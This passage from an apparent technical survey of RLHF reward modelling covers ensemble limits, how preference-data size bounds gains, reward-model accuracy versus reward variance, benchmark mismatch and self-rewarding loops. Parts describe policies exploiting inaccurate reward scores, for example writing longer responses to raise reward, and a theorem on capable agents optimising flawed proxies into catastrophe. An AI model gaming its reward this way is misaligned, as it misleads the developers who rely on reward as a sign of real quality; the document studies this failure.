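| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement came from selection, and the ensemble added at most about three points. For the two weakest writers, tuning put most of the weight on Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four scorers, so much of the benefit came from identifying the best one.

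The more errors an ensemble's members share, the less the ensemble can gain. Wang and colleagues calculate this for questions with two possible answers and scorers with normally distributed errors. If one scorer is right 84% of the time, ten equally good scorers with independent errors are right 99.9% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten scorers reach 91%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, including any that come from a wrong preference model, and averaging their scores does not remove those errors.

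## How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Unlike averaging, new comparisons can correct some of the errors that reward models share, and Aouad and colleagues ask how much this is worth. Suppose a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget K, the largest divergence from the starting policy that the developer will accept. They find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

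√(min{log M, K}).

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so a larger budget does not help when log M is smaller, and more data do not help when K is smaller.

### A pool of independent responses

Their model contains a pool of responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The developer collects M comparisons between responses in the pool. A new prompt then arrives, and each response suits it with probability p. The policy can use the comparison labels to pick one of the suitable responses. The starting policy's choice does not depend on the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The gain is the new policy's expected true reward minus μ.

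Treating suitability as random is a crude way to represent how comparisons made for one prompt may not help with another. The independence assumption matters more, because it means that learning about one response reveals nothing about the rest, whereas a real reward model can generalise from the answers it was trained on to similar ones.

### The limit set by the KL budget

The first half of the proof shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K).

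1. For any function f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy.
2. Let f be t · (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The starting policy picks without regard to reward, so the logarithm in step 1 is at most t²σ²/2.
3. Therefore t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

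A budget of 4 therefore allows a gain of at most 2.83σ, and doubling that gain would take a budget of 16.

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) uses the same inequality to bound the error of a statistical analyst who looks at many estimates and reports the most striking one. If 2,000 genes have no real effect and their estimates have independent normal errors, the largest estimate is on average at most 3.9 standard deviations too high. Selection picks out noise in this example and true reward in Aouad and colleagues' model, and a policy that selects by an imperfect proxy picks out some of both.

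Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this limit holds even if rewards are not normally distributed, as long as extreme rewards under the starting policy are no more common than a normal distribution would allow. No training algorithm can exceed the limit unless the starting policy produces very good responses more often than that.

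### The limit set by the comparisons

The second half uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.

1. A response that appears in no comparison has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels are, so picking it brings no gain on average.
2. Let Z be the amount by which the best response that is both compared and suitable exceeds μ, or 0 if none does. The gain is at most the average of Z.
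3. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t · (reward − μ)) over these responses. On average there are at most 2pM of them, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).
4. The average of tZ is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ), so gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier bound with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best choice of t gives

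gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose each response suits one prompt in a hundred. With 600 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 2.26σ, which is less than a budget of 4 would allow. With 300,000 comparisons, the data would allow 4.17σ, so the budget becomes the tighter limit.

A developer should therefore let K grow like log M. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so N should grow as a power of M. Optimising further gains nothing in the theoretical model and risks over-optimisation with a real reward model.

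Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking if the labels contain no mistakes. For each new prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable ranked responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. When the amount of data is the tighter limit and M is large, this achieves about 71% of the maximum, because log √M is half of log M. Aouad and colleagues choose both the comparisons and the starting policy, which picks only compared responses whenever any are suitable, so the result shows what is possible. A typical dataset may do worse.

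### Peak reward from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

The experiment used proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, but the 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied all the labels. The training datasets ranged from two prompts to a thousand, with 300 pairs of responses per prompt. For each of 128 other prompts, a language model wrote 8,192 candidate responses. Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about 8, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

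They also tried exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each candidate by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This approximates the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ. They did not train any policy, so the experiment leaves out the errors that training introduces.

They then fitted the formula a + b · f(M) to the peak scores of ten models in each setting, with four choices of f. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak scores that each formula explains, for four of the ten settings.

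| Proxy and labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no mistakes | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, Bradley-Terry | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, Bradley-Terry | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, no mistakes | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, with log M fitting slightly better under Bradley-Terry labels. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better (p < 0.05).

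The formulas √(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they agree at both ends of that range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. They differ more at larger scales. Going from 300,000 comparisons to a billion would add 98% of the earlier rise under √(log M), and 131% under log M.

Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of 1.4. The gain can grow by a different factor because it also depends on the fitted constants a and b. The theoretical limit rises faster when few responses suit a given prompt, by a factor of 1.8 with p = 0.01.

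Larger datasets also meant longer training, which could explain some of the improvement. The researchers went through each dataset once and updated the reward model after every 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. An earlier check by Gao and colleagues suggests that new data matter more than longer training. Their gold score did not change when they went through the same comparisons four times instead of once, but it rose substantially when they used four times as many comparisons. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, a threshold that a smooth law in log M does not predict.

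Finding the peak also requires the gold score. The fitted law therefore gives the gain for a developer who knows exactly when to stop optimising, and a developer without access to the true reward may gain less.

### Labels from an exactly correct preference model

In the runs with Bradley-Terry labels, the preference model was exactly correct, although about a third of the labels were wrong. The peak score still followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963.

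The proof shows why a correct preference model does not remove the limit. The only fact it uses about the labels is that they depend on nothing but the rewards of the compared responses and chance, so the limit is the same whether or not the chooser makes mistakes, and whether or not the program knows how the chooser decides. The proof does not carry over directly to regret labels in tasks with many steps, because those labels also depend on the values of states outside the compared clips.

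With noisy labels, the theory guarantees much less about how close a policy can come to the limit. The proof ranks responses by their share of wins and subtracts an allowance for ranking errors. If the chooser's noise has the same scale as σ, this allowance is more than 30,000σ at 300,000 comparisons, far larger than any possible gain. Another part of the proof guarantees some gain, but the constant in that guarantee may be tiny. At practical scales, the evidence that noisy labels follow the law therefore comes from the experiment. The experiment doesn't cover human labels, which may come from people with different standards.

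### One unlucky label

In the theoretical model, the gain from optimisation levels off, but more optimisation never lowers the expected true reward. It can't do so because the proxy score of each response is its expected true reward given all the labels. A policy's expected proxy score therefore equals its expected true reward, so raising one raises the other. Calculating this proxy requires the correct preference model and the correct distribution of rewards before any labels arrive.

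Developers usually fit the reward under which the observed labels are most probable, but this can produce very inaccurate rewards when data are scarce. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once, with all labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. The single comparison between A and C has a 0.27 probability of favouring C. If it does, raising C's score always improves the fit, however high the score already is, because no other comparison involves C.

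Suppose training stops when the scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C, and the starting policy gives them probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The true reward equals the probability of A, which the table shows as the KL penalty weakens.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Probability of A | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 2% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 1 | 60% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 66% |
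| 0.25 | 1% | 99% |

The true reward rises while the optimiser uses the difference between A and B, which the data establish well, and then falls as it exploits the inaccurate score of C. This happens even though the preference model is correct and 1,000 of the 1,001 comparisons led to accurate scores.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons, there is a problem of this kind in which full optimisation picks a worthless response with probability at least 0.09. In their construction, the rare comparison appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets, and its label is wrong in 27% of those. With a fixed way of choosing pairs and unlimited labels, the fitted reward converges to the true one, so a correct preference model is sufficient in that limit. It is not sufficient for a finite dataset that barely covers some responses.

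They found the same pattern in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry model, then trained smaller proxies on these labels. When they trained a policy against such a proxy with PPO, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps. This experiment included policy training, which Aouad and colleagues left out.

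One remedy, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces each label with the reward model's prediction. Scores for frequently compared responses have time to approach the right values, while those for rarely compared responses stay close to where they started. In the language-model experiments, the true reward kept growing. The method depends on timing, though, because analysis shows that if it ran for ever, every label would end at one half and all differences in score would disappear.

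### When optimisation can end below the starting point

In Aouad and colleagues' model, a policy that optimises a meaningless reward still earns μ on average, the same as the starting policy. That assumption is reasonable for choosing among ordinary chatbot answers but not for an agent that can change the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead assumes that most possible outcomes are much worse than the present situation. A robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm, but a highly capable robot with a random goal may rearrange its surroundings into something nobody wants.

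The information in a proxy can be measured by its mutual information with the true reward, in bits. A dataset of comparisons needs at least that many bits to convey the proxy. A theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent needs a proxy with an impractically large amount of information for its optimum to be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. This resembles the advice to match K to log M, but exceeding the limit does much more harm. The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a fixed reward for outcomes, so it describes an extreme case and does not predict how current systems will behave.

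### Choosing comparisons during training

Aouad and colleagues analyse a fixed dataset. If earlier labels determined which pairs to compare next, the limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) would still hold in their model, because nobody knows anything about a response before its first comparison. But a policy could come closer to it. With error-free labels, a knockout tournament finds the best of 300,001 responses in 300,000 comparisons, and the limit for that best response is 5.0σ. The same number of comparisons covers every pair among only about 775 responses, which lowers the limit to 3.6σ.

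In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model, the policy, using labels that a larger reward model supplied through the Bradley-Terry model. The policy generated sixteen responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the preferred response in each pair. The method then obtained a label for the pair on which their predictions differed most, and updated both its own reward model and the policy as labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the win rate of ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses.

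Earlier methods that used fresh labels still improved at first and then deteriorated sharply, even when the preference model was correct. Asghari and colleagues prevented this decline by adding a small positive constant to the signal that updates the policy. Because the constant changes the policy update and not the reward model, faulty rewards may not have been the only cause of the decline.

They also project that a million well-chosen comparisons would match a billion ordinary ones. This thousandfold saving is extrapolated from curves that end at 200,000 comparisons, and the gain in reward would be smaller than the size of the saving suggests. If reward grows with √(log M), going from a million ordinary comparisons to a billion raises √(log M) by only 22%. When reward grows this slowly, matching even a modest improvement in method takes an enormous amount of additional data.

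## More accurate reward models that train worse policies

Before training a policy on a reward model, a developer needs to know whether the reward model is good enough. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the preferred response. Benchmarks use this number to compare reward models, and developers can calculate it from preference labels without knowing the true reward.

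In Gao and colleagues' minimal example, where the proxy is the true reward plus normally distributed noise, accuracy tells a developer everything. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out numerically how accuracy then relates to the share of the proxy gain that is real. Their equations also have an exact solution:

real share of the gain = cos²(π · (1 − accuracy)).

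With 60% accuracy, about a tenth of the gain is real. With 75% it is half, and with 90% it is nine tenths.

Fitted reward models do not follow this curve closely. When Wen and colleagues optimised against several proxies with similar accuracy, the true reward fell in some cases but not in others. Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, wherever the error occurs. It also ignores how far apart the scores are, which strongly affects training.

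### A perfect ranking that barely trains

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the distance between scores by reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses, so it is low when the policy's usual responses all score about the same.

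Suppose a policy gives three responses to a prompt with equal probability:

| | True reward | Flat reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Mediocre response | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Bad response | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

The reward variances are

flat: (0.01² + 0² + 0.01²) / 3 = 0.00007

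spread-out: (0.5² + 0.5² + 0²) / 3 = 0.17.

The flat model ranks everything correctly, but its variance is 2,500 times lower. In the simplified model of policy-gradient training described earlier, the true reward rises at a speed of

Σ probability² · (score − average score) · (true reward − average true reward).

This gives 0.001 for the flat model and 0.028 for the spread-out one, so the less accurate model initially improves the policy 25 times as fast.

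Best-of-N selection reverses the order of the two reward models. With two samples, the flat model yields an average true reward of 0.72 and the spread-out one 0.61, because selection uses only the model's ranking of the samples. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

The flat scores are the true reward on a compressed scale, so multiplying them by 50 would restore the original distances. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But they rescale each model's scores by a single factor for all prompts, which cannot help a model that separates responses widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. They also warn that larger scores amplify the sampling noise in each training step. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change their results.

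### The lower bound on training time

Their main theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount:

time ≥ constant · (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts, for the policy at the start of training. The constant depends on the required increase, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and the network. The bound holds whether the reward in question is the proxy or the true one. The proof has three steps:

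1. If the reward variance is low, the gradient, which tells training how to change the policy, is close to zero.
2. The gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. But its own rate of change is also small when the variance is low, so it stays small for a long time.
3. The policy therefore hardly moves, and if the policy hardly moves, no reward can change much.

Lowering the variance by a factor of 2,500 makes this minimum time about 14 times longer. For a policy with a separate parameter for each response, the proof gives an exponent of −1/2, so the same reduction makes the minimum time 50 times longer. These are only minimum times, so high variance does not guarantee fast training.

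A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy of this simpler kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives one very good response a high score and all the others low scores that rank them in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it can rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. The policy still improves quickly if it already gives the good response reasonably often.

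Razin and colleagues prove that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly, so accuracy is not harmful. But the theorem also implies that even a perfectly correct preference model will train a policy slowly if the true reward is flat over the responses the policy usually gives.

### Seven rewards for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. The proxies differed in what share of these comparisons used the policy's own responses and what share used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate proxy by taking the gold scores and shrinking them a thousandfold on half of the training prompts.

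| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold, flattened on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

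Training on the flattened gold reward raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy raised the gold score faster than the gold reward did. With longer training against a proxy, however, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also reached a given gold score with a smaller KL divergence.

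The flattened reward is an artificial case that gives almost no signal on half of the prompts, so slow progress is unsurprising. The comparison with the unmodified gold reward is more informative because nobody deliberately flattened that reward.

After one epoch, the six proxies' reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold score. For accuracy, the correlation was negative, partly because the perfectly accurate proxy was the flattened one. In other settings, variance alone was a much weaker guide:

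| Policy | Reward variance | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the proxies' training data | 0.26 | 0.29 |

In the last setting, the five learned proxies had nearly equal variances, so variance could explain little. The combined measure did better in every row, which fits the theory. Variance affects how fast the policy moves, and accuracy affects whether it moves in a useful direction.

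Razin and colleagues illustrated the second point by training six small policies with each of four public reward models. The model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but the gold score rose the least or second least. The model with the highest RewardBench score produced the largest gold increase for four of the six policies, though several differences were within the variation between runs. For one policy, a reward model that scored 74.5 on RewardBench produced a clearly larger gold increase than the one that scored 90.9 (0.32 versus 0.28).

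### Errors that harm, errors that help

Reward variance measures how much the scores differ, but not which of them are wrong. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on policy-gradient training:

| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful | Training may settle on the bad response |
| A bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best one, and is more common than the best one | Harmful | Training can stall near the bad response |
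| A response wrongly scores below the policy's average | Benign, unless it is the best response | Training makes it rarer |
| A response that the policy almost never gives has a wrong score | Benign | It has little weight in each update |
| A mediocre response scores too low, and is more common than the best one | Beneficial | Training avoids stalling near it |

The second and last rows depend on the trap described earlier, in which a policy gets stuck near a mediocre answer. In one of the paper's simulations, the best response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 45%. The policy's average reward is 0. A response becomes more common only if its push is larger than the probability-weighted average push.

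| | Push on the best response | Push on the mediocre response | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 0.05 · (1 − 0) = 0.05 | 0.5 · (0.8 − 0) = 0.40 | 0.135 |
| Mediocre response scored −1 | 0.05 · (1 + 0.9) = 0.095 | 0.5 · (−1 + 0.9) = −0.05 | −0.027 |

With correct scores, the best response therefore becomes rarer at first, even though it has the highest reward. As the policy produces the mediocre response more and more often, the average reward approaches 0.8. If the best response's probability has fallen to 1% by then, its push is only 0.01 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.002. With the wrong score for the mediocre response, the best response becomes more common from the start.

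Shang and colleagues prove that escaping the trap takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13), where p is the best response's initial probability, while training without the trap takes time at most proportional to 1/p. The guaranteed ratio of the two times therefore grows only as p^(−1/13), so it roughly triples when the best response is initially a million times rarer.

These calculations treat each response separately, but in a language model, making one response more likely also affects similar ones. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it need not hinder learning the best one, but if making the mediocre response more likely makes the best one less likely, the policy may never reach the best response.

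Partial credit can cause the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. But in the main example, the all-or-nothing reward worked in only about half of the runs. In the others, the model learned neither constraint because it rarely produced a response that satisfied both. With some other pairs, the model learned both constraints from partial credit but not from the all-or-nothing reward.

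### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

Developers can't see the true reward, so they cannot sort errors into these categories exactly. Shang and colleagues instead change which errors count. In ordinary accuracy, a reward model gets an item right if

highest score among the rejected responses < score of the preferred response.

Harm-aware accuracy counts a wrong ranking as an error only if the rejected response scores higher than both the preferred response and the average of the policy's own responses. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.3, the rejected one 0.4 and the policy's responses 0.6 on average. The ranking is wrong, but it doesn't count as an error because both responses score below the policy's average, so training would make both less likely.

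The researchers trained four language models of up to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 public reward models, running each combination three times. They compared each reward model's accuracy with the increase in gold score. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy, rather than the highest ordinary accuracy, usually lost less of the possible gain. The advantage held with another dataset, with another gold reward and with a GPT model as judge.

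It still predicted the increase in gold score poorly, with a rank correlation that stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

The new measure can also be too lenient. It is never lower than ordinary accuracy, and a reward model that scores the policy's responses above every test response gets 100%, however badly it ranks the test responses. This could become a problem when the policy is already better than the models that generated the test responses, since most of those responses would then score below the policy's average.

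### Good at selecting, bad at training

Larger experiments show that a benchmark can predict best-of-N results well and still mislead a developer about training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. The prompts test factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and handling questions with several right answers. For most items, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

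For the best-of-N test, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, and 113 reward models each selected one response per prompt. The reward models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

The researchers then trained the same Tulu model with PPO, once with each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by the language model they started from and the comparisons they learned from. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

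| Starting model | Comparisons | Number | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu, some with Skywork added | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu, deliberately corrupted | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, some with Skywork added | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

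The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at selecting responses, but training against it raised the Tulu model only from 54.1 to 54.5. Training against another reward model, which scored 49.8 on the benchmark, raised the Tulu model to 60.2. Among the nine sound reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit. The benchmark did identify the corrupted reward models, which trained worse policies.

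Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage here includes later training as well as the base model, so Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though both were trained from Llama 3.1 8B. The last row of the table suggests that a mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts also does harm, though less.

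The gap remained in repeat PPO runs that used the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty. Other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, showed the same pattern, so one set of test questions does not explain it.

The cause is less clear. In a separate test, reward models tended to rank responses from their own starting model, or from its relatives, higher than other reward models did. This bias could pull a policy in an unhelpful direction. Choosing among 16 responses limits the KL divergence to 1.8, which keeps the selection close to what the Tulu model already writes, while PPO can move further into text that the reward model scores inaccurately. Low reward variance on the Tulu model's responses is another possible cause.

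The result is also based on one policy and three Llama-based reward models, and it does not hold everywhere. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a Llama-based reward model produced the largest increase in gold reward for Pythia-2.8B, which comes from an unrelated family. Those runs were short and were evaluated with a gold reward model instead of standard tests, so the mismatch between model families might have done harm later or in ways that the gold reward did not measure.

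Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Test prompts that differ from training prompts

A benchmark also uses different prompts from those in a developer's training run. Wen and colleagues studied the effect of this difference with ten reward models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Every model served as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

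When the accuracy test and the optimisation used the same RewardBench prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. GPT-4o then either rephrased a growing share of the test prompts or replaced them with new prompts of the same type. The correlation for PPO weakened steadily as the share grew. Rephrasing affected best-of-N less.

The type of prompt also mattered, though less predictably. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on other types. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts was the worst predictor of mathematics results, with a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO because training on any of them changes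 the same network.

When Shang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their 13 reward models on RewardBench 2 instead of on the training prompts, accuracy correlated negatively with the increase in gold score for all four language models.

The two papers also differ on how well accuracy predicts policy quality when the prompts match, probably largely because they used different sets of reward models. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models shared a starting model and differed only in the amount of random label noise, which lowers accuracy on all kinds of responses. The 13 public models differed in size, origin and training data, so they could have similar accuracy but very different faults.

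The same contrast may explain why studies disagree about whether the test should use the policy's own responses. Using them did not consistently improve the prediction in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but it mattered a great deal in Razin and colleagues'. Their proxy trained only on UltraFeedback responses correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs of UltraFeedback responses but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy, and proxies of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Training on another model's responses creates this gap in accuracy, while random label noise does not.

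The quality of the test responses also matters. For best-of-N, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs of a middling and a poor response. For PPO, pairs of a very good and a middling response worked better. This makes sense because PPO optimised harder and moved the policy towards high-scoring responses, where the reward model's accuracy mattered most. Using five responses per prompt instead of two slightly improved the predictions.

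### When to rely on accuracy

Accuracy is most useful for best-of-N selection and for rejecting clearly bad reward models. It can also help in comparing versions of one reward model that share a starting model and differ mainly in label quality, if the test uses the prompts and kinds of responses that will occur in the policy's training. It is a poor basis for choosing between unrelated reward models that score reasonably well.

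*R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which score similarly on the main reward-model benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions. Although the reward rose steadily in both runs, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

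In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), larger reward models generally trained better policies, but a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a chatbot test. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model increased its reward by writing longer responses. Response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher.

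The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that training also changes the responses the reward model scores, so even a test on the policy's own responses describes only the start of the run. Reward variance has the same limit, since Razin and colleagues measure it for the initial policy.

The direct alternative is to train a policy and evaluate it with something other than the reward model. Wen and colleagues point out that this is expensive, and that a bad result does not show whether the reward model or the policy optimisation caused it.

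## Language models trained on their own preference labels

A language model can also label its own outputs. It writes several responses to a prompt, judges which are better, and trains on those preferences. Developers often repeat this for several rounds, with the newly trained model as the next judge. Self-labelling appeals to them mainly because human labels are expensive.

Knox and colleagues generated their gridworld labels from a reward they had fixed beforehand, so a learned reward could be checked against it. When a language model labels its own outputs, there is no such reward. Even if the Bradley-Terry model described those labels exactly, fitting it would recover the judge's standards, including its mistakes. Only an outside check can show whether the model has improved, and it matters a lot whether that check is a person, an answer key or another language model.

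### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, hoped that a judge that improves along with the policy would escape the limits of human labels. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, which they had selected for agreement with human rankings. Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
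2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. It grades every response out of 5, three times, and averages the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded responses form a pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| | Before self-labelling | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
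| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The win rate doubled, but responses also became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. On the three tests with answer keys, the model got slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and agreed with GPT-4 that the later models were better. That check didn't rely on a language model's judgement, but it was small, and length can influence human judges too. The training also didn't depend only on the model's own judgements, because another company's model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop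 each run.

The model became a slightly better judge without any new grading examples, but the wording of the grading instructions mattered far more. Before the model had learned from grading examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time under the chosen instructions and 26.6% of the time under another five-point scale.

### Preferences that lose their contrast

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Its win rate against a GPT-4 model rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. Its Arena-Hard score peaked at 9.4 after the third round, then fell to 8.8, a drop small enough to be noise.

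They attribute the slowdown to the rejected responses, which improve along with the chosen ones. The gap in quality between the two, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. Each DPO update combines a change that makes the chosen response more likely with one that makes the rejected response less likely. If the two responses are nearly the same, these changes almost cancel, and the model learns little even from a correct label.

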